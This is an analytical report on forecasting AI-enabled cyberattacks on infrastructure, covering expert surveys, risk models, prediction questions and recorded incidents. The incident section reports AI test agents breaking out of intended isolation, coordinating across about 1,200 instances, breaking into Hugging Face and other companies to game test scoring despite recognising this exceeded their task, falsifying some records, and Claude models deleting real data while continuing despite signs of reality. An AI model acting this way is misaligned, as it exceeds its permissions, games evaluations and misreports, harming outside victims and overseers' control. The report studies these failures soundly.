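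Asking about risks one at a time can produce much higher totals. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18 = 85%. The implied total is lower because the risks overlap and the definition includes harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. It is still hard to reconcile with the LEAP experts' estimate of a 16% chance by 2031 of an event with a threshold of only 50 deaths.

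### Cybercrime losses

LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses are easier to check, because the FBI publishes a figure every year. Americans reported losses of $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table compares the experts' median forecasts with an extrapolation of that growth, which was about 27% a year.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Growth since 2022 continues |
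|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Even with rapid AI progress, the typical expert expects losses to grow more slowly than they have since 2022. The experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses reaching $93 billion or more in that scenario, so they considered it possible that the trend would continue. Three years is a short record to extrapolate from, and fast growth has to slow eventually. But forecasters underestimated several other AI trends in the same way.

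The $6 billion gap in the 2026 column seems too large. The year was almost half over when the experts answered, and how far AI advances by 2030 can have little effect on fraud in 2026. Some gap is justified, because rapid progress by 2030 would be a sign that AI was already helping criminals more in 2026.

These losses are also a poor measure of danger to infrastructure. Respondents expected much of the growth to come from deception, such as deepfakes and personalized messages. The FBI's total includes fraud against individuals, but it might rise very little after an attack that cut off a town's water.

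### Warnings from officials and insiders

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, ties its wording to probability ranges. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%. This makes its warnings easier to score than most, provided the predicted events are clearly defined.

Forecasts of AI damage to infrastructure are often unreliable. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, describes a realistic possibility that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. That forecast assumes that defenders respond late or not at all, and it is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of vulnerability. The assessment's judgment that fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely by 2027 is easier to test.

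In November 2026 the NCSC called it highly likely that ransomware involving AI-powered malware would hit British critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says*. Ransomware locks a victim's computers or data until the victim pays. One attack would fulfill the forecast even if it did little damage, so a hospital losing its appointment system for a morning might count. In June the NCSC had made a broader forecast, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure by 2028. That would be far more serious, but it is unclear how many attacks amount to "at scale".

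In the United States, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Most respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. This shows that they are worried, but not how large they think the risk is. Someone who sees a 1% risk and would accept 0.5% counts the same as someone who sees a 50% risk and would accept 10%. The respondents named speed of response as the biggest gap in defenses against AI threats, and they disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control over AI before it mattered.

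The survey's foreword presents the sample size as protection against bias, but no sample size corrects for who agrees to take part. A sample of about 100 also leaves a random error of up to ten percentage points. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. The people who accepted the invitation may have been unusually concerned about AI, though the institute's support doesn't make their answers wrong.

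Seven former officials and security experts described what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like for Axios' *The Big One*. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called an attack of unprecedented scale "assured" and added, "Maybe one year, five years? We just don't know." Leon Panetta, who warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012, now worries that AI will help adversaries cut off power and disable the backups. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expects a narrower attack on a few targets or one industry, since an attacker would gain little by using its best tools on everything.

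The Axios column *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that enthusiasts and critics of AI agree that cyber disruptions will become a way of life. A Ukrainian summary of the column, InternetUA's *Кібератаки можуть стати постійною загрозою у 2027 році* (2026), adds that Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund, manages its money on the assumption that there is a one-in-three chance of an attack destabilizing the economy within a year. If the chance were the same every year, the chance of at least one such attack over five years would be 87%. Bridgewater's forecast is better than Hayden's because it gives a probability and a deadline, but it is unclear what would count as "destabilizing". An investor may also plan for a larger risk than it believes in, because being unprepared could cost more than being overcautious.

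### Multiplying an attack's parts

A cyber risk model needs estimates of both how likely an attack is and how much it would cost the victim. Insurers have long modeled the cost. Estimates of the likelihood remain mostly qualitative, according to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026).

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The scenarios range from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a government stealing secrets, and two of them concern sabotage of a smaller and a larger power company. In each, the expected damage in a year is

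attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 20 groups each make five attempts a year, that 4% of attempts succeed and that each success does $3 million in damage. That gives four successes and $12 million in damage a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the total rises to about $61 million, about five times as much, because 1.5^4 ≈ 5.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes the same approach and subtracts the damage that would have happened without AI. In the example, AI's contribution would be $49 million. But the paper's main calculation holds the damage per successful attack fixed. If AI raises only the other three factors by half, its contribution falls by more than 40%, to $28.5 million.

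An attack's chance of success is itself the product of the chances for each step, because Murray and colleagues assume that every step must succeed. If each of five steps has a 50% chance, the overall chance is 3%. If AI raises each step's chance to 60%, the overall chance rises to 8%, and if better defenses lower each to 40%, it falls to 1%. Murray and colleagues leave out any response by defenders because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster. They also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI. Both assumptions raise the estimates.

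The method depends on a baseline, the level of risk without AI. Murray and colleagues estimated it from past cases, government and industry data, and expert review. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. For an attack that has never happened, the baseline is zero, so multiplying it can't produce a useful estimate. The method would be more suitable if the NCSC is right that AI mostly helps attackers exploit old weaknesses. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but unlikely to change attackers' goals.

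### Human and simulated experts

There are no data on how much a better AI system would raise each factor, so Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate it, and nine took part. The experts considered tasks of increasing difficulty from two tests of AI hacking skill. For each task, they estimated how attacks would change if AI could do it, giving a best guess, a high and a low value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

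Each scenario needed about 50 estimates per person, so the human experts covered only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight, including both power company scenarios, an AI model simulated five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In the scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies three quantities, so these differences compound, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated one. The gap would have been larger if all three quantities had been 70% lower, which would have made the simulated total 0.3^3 = 2.7% of the human one.

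The human experts were not always careful. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task, easy or hard. The simulated experts sometimes gave lower damage estimates for a more capable AI system, which makes no sense because they had information that it could also do all the easier tasks.

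Murray and colleagues combined the answers using a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks one expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies these values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in the other two, government espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. In the simulated experts' reasoning, AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a flaw in the method. The simulated experts' estimates had narrower, more even ranges than the baseline, which removed the very high values that pull up an average.

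For the large power company, the simulated experts' estimates were that current AI could not help much with the most sophisticated work, but that AI able to do every task in the tests probably could. AI may reach that level soon. The best score on Cybench, one of the tests, rose from about 55% at the time of the study's latest simulations, in October 2025, to 82% by the end of that year. Murray and colleagues describe their exact numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, and advise against using them for decisions.

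### How threefold errors add up

Murray and colleagues use four factors and suggest adding a fifth, the chance that attackers gain full access to a capable AI system. If each of the five could plausibly be three times too high or too low, the uncertainty in the total would depend on whether the errors are related.

When a model multiplies five inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 3, the combined uncertainty depends on whether the errors are independent. Independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, their combined size grows with the square root of their number, so the total uncertainty is a factor of 3^√5 ≈ 12. A best estimate of $100 million a year would then have a range of about $9 million to $1.2 billion. If all the errors point the same way, the factor is 3^5 = 243 and the range is about $400,000 to $24 billion.

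The errors are likely to be partly correlated. If AI is more useful to attackers than an expert believes, the expert will underestimate how many people attack, how often they attack and how many succeed. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined uncertainty would be about 70-fold. The simulation accounts for some of this correlation by taking all its values from one expert at a time, which keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, but it can't correct for an error that all the experts share.

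The models estimate the ratio of damage with AI to damage without it more reliably than they estimate total damage. If the baseline number of attackers is three times too high, both damage estimates will be three times too high, and their ratio won't change. The models may therefore help a company decide which defense to improve first, even though an insurer can't use them to estimate what next year's attacks will cost.

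Rare, enormous losses also make average damage hard to estimate. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $10 billion, the average is about $101 million, and nearly all of it comes from the last attack. An expert asked for a typical value could easily leave that attack out. Murray and colleagues recommend estimating such extreme losses separately.

### A week without power for 100 million people

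*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines one extreme case. To do $100 billion in damage, attackers would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

An outage that leaves 100 million people without power for seven days amounts to 700 million person-days, at a cost of about $140 per person-day. An outage one ten-thousandth that size amounts to 70,000 person-days, equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours. That would be serious for a city but nowhere near a national disaster.

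A gap this large doesn't make the attack impossible, and AI might close part of it. GovAI found no single technical problem that AI could solve to make the attack feasible. The main constraint seems to be organizational, because attackers would need many different skills and would have to coordinate them against dozens or hundreds of targets. If an attacker had to succeed at 50 independent targets, a 90% chance at each would give an overall chance of 0.5%, while a 99% chance at each would give 61%. In practice, some failures might not matter, and the outcomes would be less independent if many targets shared a weakness. But the example shows why a large increase in reliability could change the risk more than a new technique would.

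Some governments may already be able to carry out an attack that does $100 billion in damage. Fear of retaliation appears to restrain them outside wartime, so it is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk. Less skilled groups have less to fear from retaliation. But an AI system that could enable them to carry out the attack would probably pose greater dangers elsewhere, so GovAI considers the $100 billion attack a poor trigger for expensive safeguards. It considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier and a more useful warning threshold. At the same cost per person, an attack of that size would still leave 10 million people without power for a week, a thousand times the record.

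The threat of retaliation can't deter accidents. General Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Axios that a government with access to another country's food or water systems could lose control of an AI agent and accidentally cause an outage. Neither GovAI's study nor the nine models estimate the risk that an operator's own AI will make a mistake, although LEAP's panelists named such errors among the most likely causes of a major disaster.

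In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's considered a blackout of about the same size. In its scenario, a cyberattack leaves 93 million people in 15 states without power and costs insurers up to $71 billion (Fortune, 2015). Lloyd's gave it a return period of 200 years, or a 0.5% chance each year, which is about 11% over 24 years. Insurers commonly use one year in 200 as a planning standard, so the figure may reflect the scenario's purpose more than evidence about attackers.

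The US grid has since been expanding to meet demand from AI. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told Semafor that this expansion is giving adversaries more to attack (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). A larger grid has more possible entry points, but its size doesn't show how many attackers will try them. When the article was published, the US had avoided a large-scale breach.

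### Two questions that resolved "no"

Forecasters have answered a few short-range questions about AI attacks on infrastructure. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether, by the end of 2024, an AI cyberattack would get most of the blame for more than $1 billion in infrastructure damage in any G20 country. The 84 forecasters gave this about a 1% chance, and the question resolved "no".

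A later question had a much lower threshold. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered 19 large economies from December 2025 to the end of June 2026. A two-hour outage or $1 million in losses would have counted as significant disruption. The final forecast from 67 people was 4%, and the question also resolved "no".

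An attack could qualify with little damage, but the standard of proof was high. A government, security company or similar body had to link the attack to a state, and a credible source had to report that AI had played a substantial part. Investigators can take months to establish either. The result therefore shows only that nobody publicly documented such an attack in time, not that none took place. It also doesn't contradict the NCSC's forecast of 80–90%, which covers a longer period and includes attacks by ordinary criminals.

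The 4% forecast was the last before the question closed, when almost no time remained for an attack. It probably reflects doubt about whether evidence of an earlier attack would emerge, so it isn't a fair measure of what the forecasters expected in December.

Even a clean result would have taught us little. Suppose that one forecaster gives 4% on every question of this kind and another gives 1%. A quiet outcome has a probability of 0.96 according to the first and 0.99 according to the second, so it favors the second by only 0.99/0.96 ≈ 1.03 to one. Starting from even odds, the number of quiet outcomes needed to favor the second forecaster by ten to one is

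ln 10 / ln(0.99/0.96) ≈ 75

At one question every six months, collecting 75 outcomes without an attack would take more than 37 years. Asking separately about many countries would be faster, but the outcomes would not be independent, because one new AI system could raise the risk everywhere. A single attack would favor the forecaster who said 4% by four to one, canceling out about 45 outcomes without an attack. Even if the true chance is 1%, the probability of 75 outcomes in a row without an attack is only 47%.

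More common events provide evidence much faster. If the forecasters gave 40% and 10% instead, six outcomes without an event would be enough to tell them apart. Researchers can therefore use questions about brief outages or yearly fraud losses to identify a poor forecaster within a few years. But someone who predicts small attacks well may still misjudge large ones, which depend on coordination and the fear of retaliation.

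### Forecasts that disagree now

Readers can also compare existing forecasts without waiting for a disaster. The table converts several of them into a yearly chance, assuming a constant risk over the period. The Metaculus figure comes from an open question to which forecasters gave a 40% chance before 2032.

| Forecast | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater | Attack that destabilizes the economy | 33% |
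| Metaculus | AI malfunction that kills 1,000 people or does $200 billion in damage | About 8% |
| LEAP experts | AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | About 4% |
| Lloyd's (2015) | Attack that leaves 93 million Americans without power | 0.5% |

The LEAP probability is about half the Metaculus one, though it should be higher, because almost any event that met the Metaculus conditions would also meet LEAP's. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual forecaster was necessarily inconsistent, but at least one group's forecast must be quite inaccurate. Metaculus forecasters also gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill 100 people or do $1 billion in damage before 2032. Their forecast only halves when the death threshold rises tenfold and the damage threshold 200-fold, which suggests that they expect very large events to be fairly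 common among AI disasters, or that they did not adjust enough for the size of the event.

Bridgewater's figure is the furthest from the others. Its yearly probability of an attack that destabilizes the American economy is about eight times the LEAP experts' figure for a broader set of events, which would include such an attack because it would almost certainly do $100 billion in damage. Bridgewater's one-year forecast ends in November 2027. If no such attack occurs by then, the result will favor the LEAP experts' forecast by only about 1.4 to one.

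## Recorded incidents involving AI and digital infrastructure

No publicly confirmed AI attack has yet shut down a power grid or a payment system, so anyone checking these forecasts has to use records of the damage that people and faulty software have done without advanced AI, and a growing list of AI systems that entered computers without permission.

### Damage without advanced AI

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity at three regional power companies in Ukraine, the first confirmed blackout from a cyberattack. In June 2017, the malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and destroyed data on the computers it reached. US prosecutors attribute both attacks to the same unit of Russian military intelligence. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers by sending out a faulty update.

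| Event | Affected | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours | At most about $20 million |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Firms in more than 60 countries, including about 49,000 computers at the shipping company Maersk | About ten days to rebuild Maersk's network | $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, days to repair the machines | $5.4 billion for large US companies |

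The Ukrainian figure is a rough calculation that assumes each customer represents 2.5 people and all of them lost power for six hours. At the $140 per person-day implied by GovAI's American figures, the cost is about $20 million. The true cost was probably lower, since many people got their power back sooner. The NotPetya figure is a White House estimate. The CrowdStrike figure comes from the insurance firm Parametrix and leaves out smaller companies and the rest of the world.

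The blackout was short because the power companies sent staff to close the switches by hand. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update cost hundreds of times more because thousands of organizations ran the same vulnerable software, and technicians had to restore many of the machines one at a time. Better AI would make attackers more skilled and more numerous. But forecasting the damage also requires estimating how many organizations share a weakness and how fast they can recover, and AI's scores on hacking tests don't measure either.

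### Hackers who used AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used its Claude Code tool to try to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making four to six important decisions in each operation. The hackers broke into a few targets and stole information. Claude sometimes hindered the hackers by reporting logins that did not work. Anthropic based this account on its own records, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little for others to confirm it. China denied involvement.

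Reports from 2026 describe attacks with less human direction. According to CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), attackers used open-source AI agents in early July to break into government systems and at least seven energy companies, where they stole data and credentials. This is weak evidence because the article relies on foreign press reports and names none of the companies. In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* described an attack on France by Russian-speaking hackers. Whether it was the first depends on how much human direction an attack can have and still count as autonomous. The two articles also give too few details to show whether they describe different campaigns, so counting both might count one attack twice.

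Hackers also attacked water systems in dozens of small American towns in 2026. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) links a wave of attacks on utilities to AI. But CBINEWS reports no evidence that the attackers used AI on the water systems, most of which had industrial controllers exposed to the internet with default or weak passwords. AI may well be getting better at such attacks, but a rise in attacks does not show that AI caused the rise.

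### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off. Agents running on these models got internet access that OpenAI had meant to block and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production dataset servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of one group of computers.

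Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public models or datasets, according to the blog Notes by Lex, though in July the company was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also got into another technology company, Modal Labs. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or its products. The damage was therefore to confidentiality and trust, and the break-in did not interrupt any essential service.

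OpenAI missed several chances to stop the intrusion. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents' activity, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal system, and shut it down. The tests resumed two days later, and agents were on the internet again the day after that. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

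Two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assignment but still went ahead.

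METR's account is also limited because its investigators had to rely on often-unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation, so even a complete set of logs would not have been fully reliable. The investigation also left out those agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

### Claude, Gemini and Meta's models in real systems

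OpenAI's disclosure led to others. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic found a fourth in August. In all four, the exercise's instructions stated there was no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

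Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after failing to abort its task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between agents.

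These findings come from Anthropic's own investigation, although METR has agreed to investigate independently. In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behavior as reckless and the reasoning as biased toward continuing the task.

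In a recreation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The recreation was a simulation, so the rates may differ in real systems.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, with Google's Gemini entering those of three companies. Four developers have had the same kind of accident within a year, so it is hard to attribute to one company's carelessness.

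### Did AI cause the November outages?

In mid-November 2026, Americans lost access to bank accounts, email and flights within days of one another. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for about five hours on November 13, the longest such stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001. People sent the outage-tracking site Downdetector nearly 6 million problem reports in a week, the most in a year, according to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026). But the site had recorded only three major outages in 30 days, compared with the usual five. Complaints are a poor measure of how many failures occur because they rise when a failure hits a popular service.

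Walker found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, and Microsoft blamed a months-old bug, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity. According to *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026), officials ruled out SMART, an AI system the FAA had recently introduced. They blamed aging equipment. Sources told CBS News that a network update had set off the failure.

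AI may have contributed less directly. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites reports that sources at banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress that hurried repairs had caused the outages. AI had found so many security flaws that organizations were installing more updates at once than their systems could handle. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that some of these repairs caused failures. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones disagreed, telling Walker that the outages were ordinary cascading failures, in which one small fault overloads everything around it.

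The two explanations are compatible, since a hurried update can start a cascade. But an update may not be a response to AI, and Microsoft's months-old bug doesn't fit the theory very well. The headline that it "was AI" goes further than the evidence. Still, if the theory is right for even some of the outages, AI can disrupt essential services without attacking anything or making a mistake. Most forecasts of AI damage are unclear about whether such a case would count.

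### Finding flaws and repairing them

Skills that help attackers also help defenders, who can look for flaws in their own software first. In a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced repairs for 11. By 2026, one Claude Mythos model had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to an Anthropic figure that Tangermann reports.

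The number of flaws found doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Many flaws are hard to exploit, and as with the year-2000 repairs, nobody can observe the failures that would have happened otherwise. A repair also protects no one until organizations install it, and installing it can cause failures. If organizations install 10,000 extra repairs and one in a thousand causes a serious failure, they should expect about ten.

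In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of an open letter predicted more AI attacks, and more complicated ones, in the months ahead. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories also saw a "defenders' window" for fixing old weaknesses. The companies sell the tools for this work, but the argument is reasonable for software that its owners can update quickly. It is less convincing for a small water utility that has left known flaws open for years. Finding more flaws would not help such a utility much, because it mostly lacks the staff and money to fix them.

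Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps passwords, payments and messages secret, is a harder case because many systems rely on the same few methods. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found more serious weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

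The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. Three US agencies had also written on December 2 that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

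Outside experts quoted a day later by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Their comments came two days before the companies' statement, but they may still be right, because a weakness in encryption may not be enough to break it in practice. They can't easily check, because the companies are withholding their methods. For now, there is evidence of exposure but no recorded damage. Replacing cryptography in a hurry could also cause outages, as the updates in November may have done.

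### From a list of incidents to a rate

Some forecasters doubted that AI could carry out a serious intrusion without human direction. Britain's NCSC, for instance, rated fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 as unlikely (25–35%). At Hugging Face, agents found previously unknown flaws, shared what they learned and took over production systems, although nobody had told them to attack the company. If that counts as a fully automated advanced attack, the midpoint of the NCSC's range, 30%, has a Brier score of 0.49. The NCSC could reply that it meant attacks by real adversaries, and that OpenAI's staff had given the agents hacking tasks. Even so, the technical doubt behind the forecast now looks mistaken.

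The record says much less about how often AI will cause large disruptions. Suppose that capable hacking agents have existed for about 15 months, since the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, and that none has caused a large disruption. If disruptions happen at random at a rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in that time is

e^(−1.25*r*)

If large disruptions occur at an average rate of *r* a year, the probability of seeing none in 15 months falls to 5% only when *r* reaches 2.4. Fifteen months without a large disruption is therefore strong evidence only against rates above about two a year, and is consistent with every forecast from Lloyd's 0.5% to Bridgewater's 33%.

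Counting smaller incidents doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows which total to divide them by. Anthropic found its first three incidents, which involved six test runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. That is one run per 23,500 transcripts. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the four incidents already known, which involved seven runs, or one per 69 million transcripts. The two rates differ by a factor of about 3,000, and neither applies to ordinary use, where developers have more safeguards in place and few customers ask for a cyberattack, or to use by criminals seeking to carry one out. It is also unclear whether the 700 agents at Hugging Face count as one incident or 700, since they were working together.

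Costs are even harder to estimate. The published accounts list the systems that AI entered and the data it took, but there is no standard way to convert these into dollars. Someone who extrapolated from these accounts would conclude that AI intrusions cause little financial damage. In 2016, someone extrapolating from the Ukrainian blackout would have concluded the same about ordinary cyberattacks, but a year later NotPetya did about 500 times as much damage as the blackout.

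### What goes unreported

Most of these details are public because companies chose to publish them. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company did not find it until August. A company that never searches for incidents has none to disclose, so the developers with the most recorded incidents may simply be the ones that searched most thoroughly.

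Outsiders sometimes find the evidence of AI incidents first. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that researchers discovered 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. It also describes two recent physical attacks on the German power supply by human saboteurs, who did not need AI to carry them out.

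Independent investigators depend on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, though METR judged that the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of its wording and redactions, but it stands by its findings. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for deeper investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehavior back to a model's training.

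Attribution is slow even without AI. US prosecutors did not charge anyone over the Ukrainian blackout until 2020, almost five years later. Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers used its service and left records. Hackers who run an open-source model on their own computers leave no records with the developer, so investigators may see the damage but never learn how much of the work AI did.

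Near misses are the largest gap in the incident records. Airline safety improved partly because pilots and controllers can report close calls in confidence, which gives investigators thousands of warnings for every crash. A power company that stops an AI agent at its firewall has little reason to tell anyone, and may not know that the intruder was an AI agent. Records of these blocked attempts would be the best data for estimating how often attacks succeed. Models of AI damage now rely on expert guesses for that rate, among other numbers.
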